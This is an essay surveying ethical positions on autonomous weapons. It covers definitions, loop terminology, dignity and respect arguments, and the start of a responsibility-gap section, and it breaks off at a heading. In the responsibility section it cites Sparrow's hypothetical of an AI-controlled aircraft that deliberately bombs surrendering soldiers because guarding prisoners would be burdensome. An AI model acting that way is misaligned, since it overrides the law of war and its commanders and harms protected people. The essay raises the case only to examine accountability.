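# Three ethical positions on autonomous weapons: wrong in themselves, wrong to refuse, or acceptable only if a human decides

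## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do the three positions claim?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades and have used them mostly against objects, such as incoming missiles and enemy radars. Drones and artificial intelligence (AI) now make it possible to send weapons out to search for targets, including people. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Hungarian news site Qubit reported in *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) that a week-long conference of the treaty's members in Geneva ended in November 2026 without agreement on an instrument to regulate them.

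The ethical debate has three positions: autonomous killing is wrong in itself, refusing to use a machine that does better than people is wrong, and a human must make every decision to take life. How much each position forbids or demands depends on which weapons count as autonomous, which is less settled than the short definition suggests.

### Where the definitions draw the line

Much of the debate uses the Pentagon's definition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To "engage" a target means to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this definition is almost unchanged from 2012, since the drafters dropped the word "human" before "operator" but also defined an operator as a person. The wording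 may change again, because President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 and officials were still working on it in September, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found the two bodies' definitions similar but noted that no definition was universally accepted.

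It is hard to say what counts as "selecting" a target. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If that counts, autonomous weapons are more than 80 years old. Scharre and Horowitz say it does not, because the submarine's crew had already picked the ship. They therefore define an autonomous weapon as one meant to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". The Pentagon makes a similar distinction by classing weapons as semi-autonomous if they attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a whole model of tank does not. Both definitions depend on how much a person had decided before the weapon struck, not on how sophisticated the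 weapon is.

Definitions of autonomous weapons disagree about mines. In Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, calls the anti-personnel mine an old form of autonomous weapon because it goes off when someone passes, and whoever laid it cannot know whether that will be a soldier or a civilian. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual reason for excluding them, that a mine is simple and stays where someone put it. That is a reason to treat mines under separate rules, but it hardly shows that a person selects the victim.

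Ship defences against missiles fall inside both definitions. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes the short-range guns on many warships. Normally an operator identifies each incoming missile or aircraft and fires at it. When too many arrive at once, the operator switches to an automatic mode in which the computer picks the targets and shoots, and an override switch can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences with such a supervised mode in 2015. Few people object to these defences, which Gisel explains by noting that a missile has a recognisable signature and the open sea has few civilians.

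Loitering munitions that hunt radars are harder to accept without scrutiny. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars by itself and dives into one that matches its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and the person who launches it knows only that it will attack some radar somewhere in a wide area. The Harpy's sensors may be no more sophisticated than HARM's, but its longer flight and wider search area shift the choice of target from the person to the weapon.

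Drones that carry on after losing their radio link straddle the line, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* collects several:

- Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep chasing a target that an operator had chosen after the connection failed. That is semi-autonomous.
- In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and prioritise targets without a signal.
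- Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator at all, which makes it autonomous.
- Some analysts put the Turkish Kargu-2 in the same class because of its reported use in Libya without a data link. Its manufacturer disputes that.

Decision-support systems are programs that propose targets or actions but leave the attack to people. One example is the Israeli army's use of AI to compile target lists in Gaza, which Qubit mentions. Neither definition covers such systems, because a person still orders the strike, however much the software shapes the list.

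### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if someone approves each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks without approval while someone supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody has a role after activation. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft has a human in the loop, a ship's gun in automatic mode has one on the loop, and the Harpy has neither. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category roughly matches the first arrangement and its "operator-supervised" category the second, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

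The terms help only if the speaker names the task they apply to. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a target with no human starting or confirming the attack, but also writes that a human remains in the loop "at the highest level", because someone gave the robot its mission. By that standard, almost every weapon has had a human in the loop. A human on the loop can also have very little control. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisors of a missile defence may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot and able only to prevent the next one. The distinction still matters to planners. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor.

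### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all these weapons. Three of its duties come up throughout the debate, and an attack on a radar can illustrate each.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. An army may strike an air-defence radar, but not a radar that serves only civilian airliners. Proportionality is the duty to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the air-defence radar stands on the roof of a full school, it is still a military target, but attacking it may be unlawful because of the children below. Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as waiting until night, when the school is empty.

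A Harpy takes none of these steps. Horowitz observes that it will destroy a radar whether the radar is on top of a school or on a military base, so the people who launch the weapon have to make any judgement about the school. Distinction also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Gisel worries that a soldier may surrender after someone activates the weapon but before it fires.

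### Three claims

The inherent-wrong position holds that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong, however well the machine performs. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but argues that it is unethical even there, for reasons that do not rest on consequences. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* also separates doubts about what machines can do from objections that apply to simple and sophisticated machines alike. The position need not condemn every autonomous weapon. Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, does not ask for a ban on all of them, but regards the targeting of human beings by machines as a moral line that nobody may cross.

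The duty-to-use position holds that if an autonomous weapon causes less wrongful harm than people do, refusing to use it is wrong. Wrongful harm includes shooting civilians by mistake or prisoners in revenge, but not lawfully killing enemy soldiers. Horowitz attributes to Arkin, among others, the hope that machines will cause less of this harm because they feel no rage and do not tire. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* comes close to the duty-to-use position and criticizes the Pentagon's approval process as too slow. Because the position is conditional, someone can accept it and still oppose every autonomous weapon now in service, on the ground that none has met the condition.

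The human-decision position holds that machines may assist in war, but a human must make each decision to take life. One argument for it, made in an ICRC blog post (2018), is that people have duties when they use force and cannot pass those duties to a machine. Another is accountability. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of campaigning academics, adopted a statement in Berlin that it is unacceptable for machines to determine the use of force, and that at least one person must answer for each such decision. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* presents this as a new principle, not as something provable from law or philosophy. The dispute over "meaningful human control" is about how much a person must know and do before it counts as deciding. France, for example, insists on a human in the loop, while the United States asks for "appropriate levels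 of human judgement", as Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports.

These are positions, not camps. The ICRC draws on two of them, and plenty of writers hold a mixture.

### One drone, three answers

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to cover a patrol, and jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator. A few minutes later, the drone's software identifies a figure beside a wall as probably an enemy soldier with a rocket launcher. Nobody chose this person as a target before launch. Should the commander have set the drone to attack in such a case?

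Under the inherent-wrong position, the drone may not fire on its own, even if its software is nearly always right. The human-decision position also rules this out. The drone may keep its camera on the figure or fly home, but it has to wait for a person to decide before it fires. Under the duty-to-use position, the answer depends on how often this drone errs in such a scene compared with the soldiers who would otherwise have to act. If the drone does better, ordering it to hold fire is wrong, but if it does worse, there is no duty to use it.

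So a person can consistently hold both the inherent-wrong and human-decision positions, and many do, but the two claims differ. If the target were a radar with its crew in a cabin underneath, instead of the figure by the wall, the machine would be selecting an object, and on a narrow reading the inherent-wrong position would not rule out the attack. The human-decision position would, because the crew would die without anyone having decided on their deaths. Improvements in the machines also matter differently to the two positions. They should persuade someone who wants a human decision only because present machines are unreliable, but not someone who thinks the act itself is wrong.

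The inherent-wrong position forbids letting a machine kill however well it performs, so it contradicts in principle a duty to use machines that perform well enough. The two positions require opposite actions only once such a machine exists. One way to keep part of both is to rank them, as *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* does by putting duty-based arguments ahead of outcome-based ones wherever they conflict. This allows full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects but rules it out for lethal ones. The ranking is coherent, but it gives up the duty to use as stated here, because no record of good performance could then oblige anyone to let a machine kill.

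Whether the duty-to-use and human-decision positions conflict depends on circumstances. While the radio link holds, a person working with good software may make fewer mistakes than either would alone, and in that case there is no reason to remove the person. If jamming cuts the link, the two can no longer work together, so the positions are most likely to conflict over the lost drone.

If the operator had instead picked out a particular vehicle before the link failed, all three positions can accept that the drone finishes the attack. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive drew the same line, prohibiting a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact from attacking anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has a broader rule, under which a weapon that cannot stay within the intended time, area and other limits must break off or request further input.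 Neither rule fully settles how long a human decision remains valid. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm is launched at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. Under the department's definition, it is unclear whether hunting them down one by one still carries out the commander's decision. Defenders of the human-decision position also need to answer that question.

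### What critics mean by "no workable path"

A common complaint is that arguments of this kind do not help the people who must act. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that the major powers were never going to accept a ban, that the arguments for one were as muddled as the idea of meaningful human control, and that justice in war needs politically practical proposals. The article does not reject all three positions, since it also considers moral gains from autonomy. The charge that none of the three works is best read as a collection of separate objections from different critics.

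A position can be true even if it is unworkable. Torture, for example, remains wrong even if an enemy tortures prisoners. A position is unworkable if it cannot guide a commander, if nobody can check compliance, or if it stops working when an enemy ignores it or events move too fast for people to respond.

Guidance means an instruction someone can follow before launch. An officer can't follow "Attack if the drone does less wrongful harm than a soldier would" without figures for both. Checking is hard because the same drone can operate with or without human approval of each attack. In Just Security's account, Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. An inspector who examined only the aircraft could not be sure which way its owners would use it. On enemies and speed, the revised US doctrine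 that NDTV describes warns that the pace of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Warship crews have faced a small version of that problem for years, and they switch to automatic when more missiles arrive than they can handle.

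## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill?

Many objections to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if the machines improved. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow worries about a robot that cannot tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, or a gravely wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. Those are good reasons to keep that robot off the battlefield, but not to reject a better one. To show that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, an objection must hold even against a machine that never made mistakes. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that such an objection must count against the weapon even if using it would win a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops.

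Suppose the software on the drone that lost its radio link never attacks a civilian, a prisoner or a wounded man, and never causes excessive civilian harm. Suppose also that the figure beside the wall really is an enemy soldier with a rocket launcher, and that the law of war allows an attack on him. What could still be wrong with letting the drone shoot?

### A duty nobody can hand over

One answer is that the decision to kill is not the commander's to give away. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases this on the way law works. Asaro is a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of ICRAC, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

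1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone has considered whether this particular use of force is justified.
2. Whoever has that duty may pass it only to another responsible person, and must then oversee that person.
3. A machine is not a responsible person.
4. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to start lethal force, however accurate it is.

To support the first premise, Asaro looks at how soldiers decide whether a civilian has lost protection by joining the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. Applying these conditions means interpreting a stranger's situation and intentions, which is why the ICRC calls them guidelines and not rules. Asaro compares this with a court. A program might match the verdicts of good judges, but due process includes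 the right to argue to a human being that a rule doesn't fit the case. He concludes that a machine would not be an acceptable replacement however well it performed. If software ever became better than people at telling civilians from fighters, he would have it advise the soldier.

The argument passes the test by design, since none of its premises concerns accuracy. Its weak point is the first premise. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who oppose a ban, complained that objections of this kind come down to a principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which addresses human beings throughout and requires them to deliberate. But lawmakers who had never seen a machine that could pick a target naturally wrote for people, and it does not follow that they meant to forbid anything else. The comparison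 with courts is more persuasive, but a defendant gets a hearing and an enemy soldier does not, whether a drone or a sniper shoots him.

Before launch, a commander judged that force against enemy soldiers in the area was justified. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, separates two levels of choice. The person who programs the weapon to attack enemy soldiers makes what he calls the macro-choice, and the machine's selection of one soldier instead of another is a micro-choice. If the macro-choice is enough, the commander has already done what Asaro asks. Asaro would disagree, because he wants a human decision "in each and every case". He would then have to explain why each death caused by an autonomous weapon requires its own decision when each death in a mortar barrage does not.

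### Dignity, and the people who would otherwise die

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this question in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He conceded that robots would not kill from revenge or panic, and wrote that "robots also do not rape". He was also willing to suppose that they could obey the law of war and save lives on average. He then asked whether letting them decide whom to kill, even among enemy fighters, might still be inherently wrong. If it is, he argued, no degree of technical competence can justify their use.

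Heyns starts from the premise that a human being somewhere must make the decision to use lethal force and, in making it, bear the moral burden of each life lost. A machine has no morality and cannot die, so it cannot bear that burden. Heyns likens killing people without anyone bearing it to exterminating vermin, a comparison he borrows from Sparrow's earlier work. He concludes that such killing is wrong even if fewer people die overall. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," Heyns said when he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Writers on the subject usually call the value at stake human dignity. The ICRC, for instance, lists a loss of dignity among the concerns it finds most acute when autonomous weapons target people directly.

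Heyns's recommendation was milder than his argument. He urged great caution and put the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons, but did not declare every use wrong.

The usual reply is that war has never treated soldiers as individuals. Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell kills whoever is nearby, and the only reason one soldier dies rather than his neighbour is that he was a soldier in the wrong place. The same explanation applies when a machine picks him, so it is hard to see why the machine would violate his dignity if the shell did not.

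A defender of the dignity argument could say that the mortar operator at least knows what it is to die. Leveringhaus answers with the example of NATO's air war over Kosovo, in which pilots at 15,000 feet received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home without seeing anyone. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. If killing is wrong unless the killer appreciates the value of the life he takes, then much of modern warfare is wrong, along with the drone's attacks. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

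That may be too quick. The argument could require only that some person be able to think about the victim, not that anyone does. A bomber pilot can ask what is at the coordinates. Once the drone has lost its link, no one on its side can ask about the man by the wall, because no one there knows he exists. The difference is real but modest, and a cruise missile that kills a passer-by is partly like the drone in this respect.

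Mines give defenders of autonomous weapons a weaker precedent than artillery does. Like artillery, a mine kills without regard for the person, but Heyns counts the absence of human deliberation among the reasons states banned landmines. Sparrow similarly argues that comparing robots with mines may make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots.

The dignity argument is harder to defend when we consider the people whom the machine would have spared. If the army sends soldiers instead of its perfect drone, they will sometimes shoot a farmer by mistake. He would surely rather be alive than killed by a human's decision. Skerker and colleagues report that two of them had earlier argued that using a weapon far better at sparing civilians could show more respect than using ordinary means of war.

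Sparrow considers a version that appeals to consent. The historian Brian Williams argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's operations, which did far more damage. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because these civilians probably did nothing to bring about the conflict and can choose only between two ways of risking death. They may be rational to prefer drone strikes, but their preference does not justify the strikes.

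This is right about consent, but it does not address the farmer's complaint, which never depended on his having agreed to anything. He has an interest in staying alive, and anyone who would let him die to protect an enemy soldier from being killed in a certain way owes him a reason. Heyns answers that the objection to machine killing, if sound, overrides everything else, but he gives little to persuade a reader who does not already find the objection convincing.

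### Respect between enemies

Sparrow tries to say more exactly what soldiers owe to the people they kill. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), which held that even hostile treatment must be aimed at the other person as a person, in a way that he could recognise. Attacking an army's capacity to fight can meet that standard. Attacking it by starving the soldiers' countrymen cannot. A simple argument against autonomous weapons follows:

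1. A killing in war is permissible only if the killer acknowledges the humanity of the person killed and the features that make him a legitimate target.
2. When a machine selects the target, nobody does this.
3. Therefore the killing is impermissible.

Sparrow himself does not think this version works. Unless a robot is a moral agent, he says, it makes more sense to regard it as a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. She does not know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. If she can respect her enemy while using a cruise missile, she can presumably do so while using a robot. But he adds that the more advocates praise the robot for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it becomes to see it as merely carrying out someone's intention. This thought also lies behind the responsibility gap.

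Sparrow therefore grants that the officer is the killer and asks what her choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet most people regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks that whether killing by robot is disrespectful does too. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots, and takes this as evidence that people now see sending a machine to kill someone as profoundly disrespectful. If so, the officer shows disrespect by launching the weapon, whether or not it hits the right person.

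This objection applies even to a weapon with a perfect record, because it concerns the weapon's use and not its effects. But if people grew used to armed robots, as they have to cruise missiles, using them would no longer be insulting and the objection would fail. It is odd for the wrongness of something "evil in itself" to depend on public opinion. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". He insists, however, that the duty to respect an enemy is much less open to revision than the conventions that determine what counts as respect, and notes that people came to see chemical weapons as unacceptable only after a long moral argument.

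António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called these weapons morally repugnant in 2019. Leveringhaus points out in response that repugnance is a poor guide to ethics, since people can recoil from harmless things and feel nothing about dangerous ones. Skerker and colleagues think the survey needs scrutiny before anyone treats it as decisive. They also note that poison gas, napalm and other means of war commonly considered evil in themselves cause gratuitous suffering, but a robot firing an ordinary bullet need not.

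Sparrow uses revulsion more carefully than this criticism suggests. He treats it as evidence of what an act means in a society, much as an anthropologist might treat people's reactions to a gesture, and it is reasonable evidence of that. But the act is supposed to insult the enemy soldier, and one survey cannot show that his society understands it the same way.

Skerker and colleagues base their objection on a bargain among soldiers rather than on convention. People ordinarily have a right not to be killed by others. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers on both sides give up that right by becoming soldiers, but only to other agents who can reason about the value of a human life. They think a machine cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. They also hold that a soldier cannot transfer the privilege of killing to something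 that cannot bear the duties attached to it. On their view, a commander who sends the drone therefore breaks the bargain with the man by the wall.

This account explains better than a survey could why soldiers in particular might feel wronged. But it fits volunteers more easily than conscripts, and the article defers the argument about conscripts. The point about tools also applies here, because if the officer kills through the drone, she is using her own privilege and has transferred nothing. Skerker and colleagues call their account controversial and offer it mainly to explain the aversion many people feel. They take no view on whether it outweighs the lives a better weapon would save.

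### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would apply to all future machines. Their opening argument, as reconstructed in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to rules, and since nobody can, no machine can exercise it. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code of conduct was, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong.

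The blog doubts both premises. Programmers need not write out the rules, because a machine can learn patterns from many examples, which is how engineers now build most AI systems. It also seems unlikely that anyone could prove a permanent limit on machines firmly enough to settle the matter. Much of this dispute is irrelevant to the drone that never errs, because by assumption it attacks only people whom sound judgement would allow it to attack.

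It does not attack them *because* of sound judgement, though, and that is the basis of a further argument:

1. Those who kill in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have none of these.
4. Therefore an autonomous weapon that kills the right person still fails a moral requirement on killing in war.

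The first premise has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as his actions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also use the example of a racist who joins a just war to kill people of an ethnicity he hates. He follows every rule and shoots only lawful targets, but most people would still object to sending him. Like the racist, a machine does not act for good reasons, although it has no hatred.

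*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) replies that this confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. The distinction seems sound. If the racist shoots a gunman who is about to massacre a village, stopping him is right even if the racist's motive is vile.

It is also unclear whether the argument favours people over machines. A weapon that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, whereas soldiers can. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) therefore argues that the machine is preferable, on this score, to ordinary troops who will probably but not certainly act well, and that only idealised troops would be preferable to the machine. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the original argument, accept that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would count in favour of replacing them. Simpson (2024),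 in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and calls the argument unsound.

The blog uses a hypothetical example to show how preferring an attacker who acts for good reasons could lead to more mistakes. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and sometimes misreads the scene, so he picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no grasp of moral reasons picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets.

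Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer this by limiting their claim. They argue that the lack of right reasons always counts against using the weapon, not that it always forbids it, and they allow that a large enough improvement over soldiers could outweigh it. The objection therefore still applies to a machine that never errs, though such a machine's advantage over soldiers is the most likely to outweigh it. They could also look for the right reasons in the commander. If the drone is a tool, as a bullet is, the reasons that matter belong to whoever sent it.

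### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus rejects the claim that machine killing violates dignity, but he thinks that having no person present at the moment of attack removes the last chance to decide not to kill. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to, and many soldiers have held their fire even under orders. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it will carry out its program, and nobody can revise the decision. Because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, he argues that losing this chance counts against the weapon, and that those who want to use it must show a large humanitarian gain.

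Even if the drone kills only lawful targets, it may kill people whom a soldier might have spared out of mercy. The man by the wall may be nineteen and frozen with fear, and a soldier who saw that might let him go, although the law would not require it. An engineer could add rules for sparing some lawful targets, but would write them in advance, without seeing this man. Heyns similarly worried about machines that meet the minimum standard for soldiers but cannot rise above it.

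Leveringhaus raises several objections to his own argument. The first is that an enemy soldier has no right to mercy, so removing the chance of it may not wrong him. Leveringhaus replies that morality involves more than rights, and that pity can be a good reason not to do what one is entitled to do. The second is that modern weapons had reduced the chance of a change of mind long before robots. He accepts that this makes high-altitude bombing more troubling than people usually suppose, but notes that a bomber's crew must still decide to press the button. The last is that, since nobody has a right to be spared, saving enough lives could justify giving up the freedom to spare. He accepts this too, but does not say how many lives would be enough.

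The freedom that lets a soldier show mercy also lets him commit atrocities. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage against civilians. Removing people from the moment of killing prevents massacres of this kind as well as acts of mercy. MacIntosh, who defends using fire-and-forget weapons on some occasions, discusses the view that a human must be present at "the last reconsideration moment" before a weapon strikes. He regards human bias as a reason to prefer machines, which engineers could in principle design to enforce the law impartially.

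Once acts of mercy and crimes both count, the argument depends partly on how often each occurs, and nobody in this exchange offers figures. To that extent, it also depends on how well the machines perform. A weaker claim remains, which is harder to dismiss than the claim that these weapons are wrong in themselves: even a flawless machine removes something of value, and its users should have to justify removing it.

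### Where does the line fall?

Anyone who makes one of these arguments has to specify which weapons it applies to. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to select targets, that seems to rule out even the systems that defend ships against missiles, which few people object to. Either the principle is wrong or it needs to be stated more narrowly.

Sparrow narrows the objection by counting a weapon as autonomous only if it is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. That excludes Phalanx, the American ship-defence gun. It also makes unpredictability part of what distinguishes the objectionable weapons, and it is not obvious why an unpredictable choice should be more disrespectful than a predictable one. Asaro suggests that treaty negotiators could debate exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defence. His principle gives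 him a better answer, which is that missile defence needs no exemption because a missile has no life to weigh.

The other way to draw the line is by what the weapon attacks. South Korea's sentry robots on the border with the North, which Heyns listed in 2013 beside Phalanx, show the appeal of this approach. The robots found targets with infrared sensors and were operated by people, but they also had an automatic mode. In that mode they would shoot at human beings, whereas a ship's gun set to automatic usually shoots at missiles. The ICRC suggests that the ethical boundary may currently lie at weapons that target people, and that this partly explains why armed forces have mostly confined autonomous attacks to objects.

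Crewed vehicles undermine the distinction between targeting objects and targeting people. Phalanx engages aircraft as well as missiles, and an aircraft may have a pilot. A robot that hunts tanks chooses whom to kill almost as surely as one that hunts infantry. Leveringhaus expects armed forces to develop weapons of this kind, because a machine can identify a tank or a submarine much more easily than a fighter on foot. But ease of identification affects only how well a weapon performs, so the position that these weapons are wrong in themselves cannot rely on it.

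An attacker who destroys a tank has only a weak case for calling the crew's deaths a side effect. Moral theory often distinguishes harm that an attacker intends from harm that he merely foresees. Leveringhaus gives the example of a man who bombs a munitions factory and kills civilians nearby. The bomber does not need those deaths, because he would achieve the same result if nobody were there. The tank's attacker might likewise claim to want only the machine stopped, but a tank usually threatens anyone only because people are operating it, and soldiers have much less reason to attack one that its crew has abandoned.

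Most of these arguments also apply to attacks on tank crews. Sparrow's argument about respect applies to tanks, ships and aircraft, where he thinks the machines could be most reliable. The bargain among soldiers covers a gunner inside a tank as much as a rifleman outside it, and a soldier can show mercy to either. Someone who accepts these arguments should therefore object to many autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles, including some that few people have protested against. The ICRC allows for this objection when it says that ethical concerns might also justify limits on weapons aimed at objects, depending on the risk to human life.

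Another option is to object only when the machine targets a person as such. Perhaps a device that searches for human bodies in order to destroy them is especially degrading, and Heyns's image of vermin fits that case best. But this view implies that an infantryman loses a protection when he climbs into an armoured vehicle.

The right-reasons argument has a strange implication for landmines. If engineers improved a mine so that it could tell a soldier from a child, the improved mine would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but they can still prefer the mine that spares the child because they allow other considerations to outweigh their objection. Someone who thought it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, whatever the consequences, could not defend that preference as easily.

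### What a commander should do

Under the inherent-wrong position, the rule in the central case is clear: a commander must not activate a weapon that will pick out people and attack them. The commander can follow this rule without knowing any error rates.

The instruction is less clear outside that case. If missiles and crewed aircraft attack a ship together, whether the captain should switch the guns to automatic depends on which version of the position she holds. A commander who accepts Leveringhaus's argument may use the weapon if the humanitarian gain is high enough, but has no figure for how high that is. Leveringhaus also points out that nobody may be able to find an autonomous submarine and switch it off when the war ends. The submarine could then seriously endanger a passing ship, and an objection to machines choosing people offers no guidance on that danger.

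The position also does not help a commander choose among the remaining weapons. Suppose the patrol is under fire, the drone has lost its link, and the only other weapon in range is a mortar. The drone would kill the man with the rocket launcher and nobody else. The mortar might kill him, his unarmed comrades and someone in the house behind the wall. The position forbids using the drone, but whether the commander may fire the mortar depends on the ordinary rules on civilian harm, which may allow it.

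## If a machine kills wrongly, can anyone be held responsible?

Suppose an army sends an autonomous armed vehicle to block a road that enemy troop carriers have been using. The vehicle has passed its trials and is allowed to attack troop carriers without human approval. One day, low sun on the wet road distorts its sensor readings in a way that no test had produced. The software classifies a bus as a troop carrier, and the vehicle fires, killing nineteen passengers.

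When a machine kills wrongly and nobody can fairly be blamed, there is a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines in general. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch drew on it in 2012.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and rules out each candidate in turn.

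The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever deploys it has accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its makers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces usually hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for a weapon that is merely unreliable, but he doubts that it applies to one that really chooses its own targets. Her control shrinks as the machine makes more of the choice, and at some point she would be punished for a decision she did not control.

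The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. An army could destroy it or lock it up, but Sparrow thinks this would count as punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Sparrow adds that a machine that could suffer would have moral claims of its own. Sending it to war would then defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers, because the machine would itself be a soldier. With programmers, commanders and machines all ruled out, nobody is left to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

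Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do, but children are too young to bear the blame. He expects armed machines to likewise become more than tools but less than moral agents, and to remain so for the foreseeable future.

This matters to him because he thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Responsibility also matters in practice, because a ban on attacking civilians will restrain few people if prosecutors can never find anyone to charge. An army that uses these weapons must therefore either hold nobody responsible, which is unfair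 to the victims, or punish an officer unfairly.

Sparrow limits the argument in two ways. He concedes that accidents happen in every war, and he condemns only those means of fighting that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible. He also wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 still resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray.

### Four ways to answer for a bus

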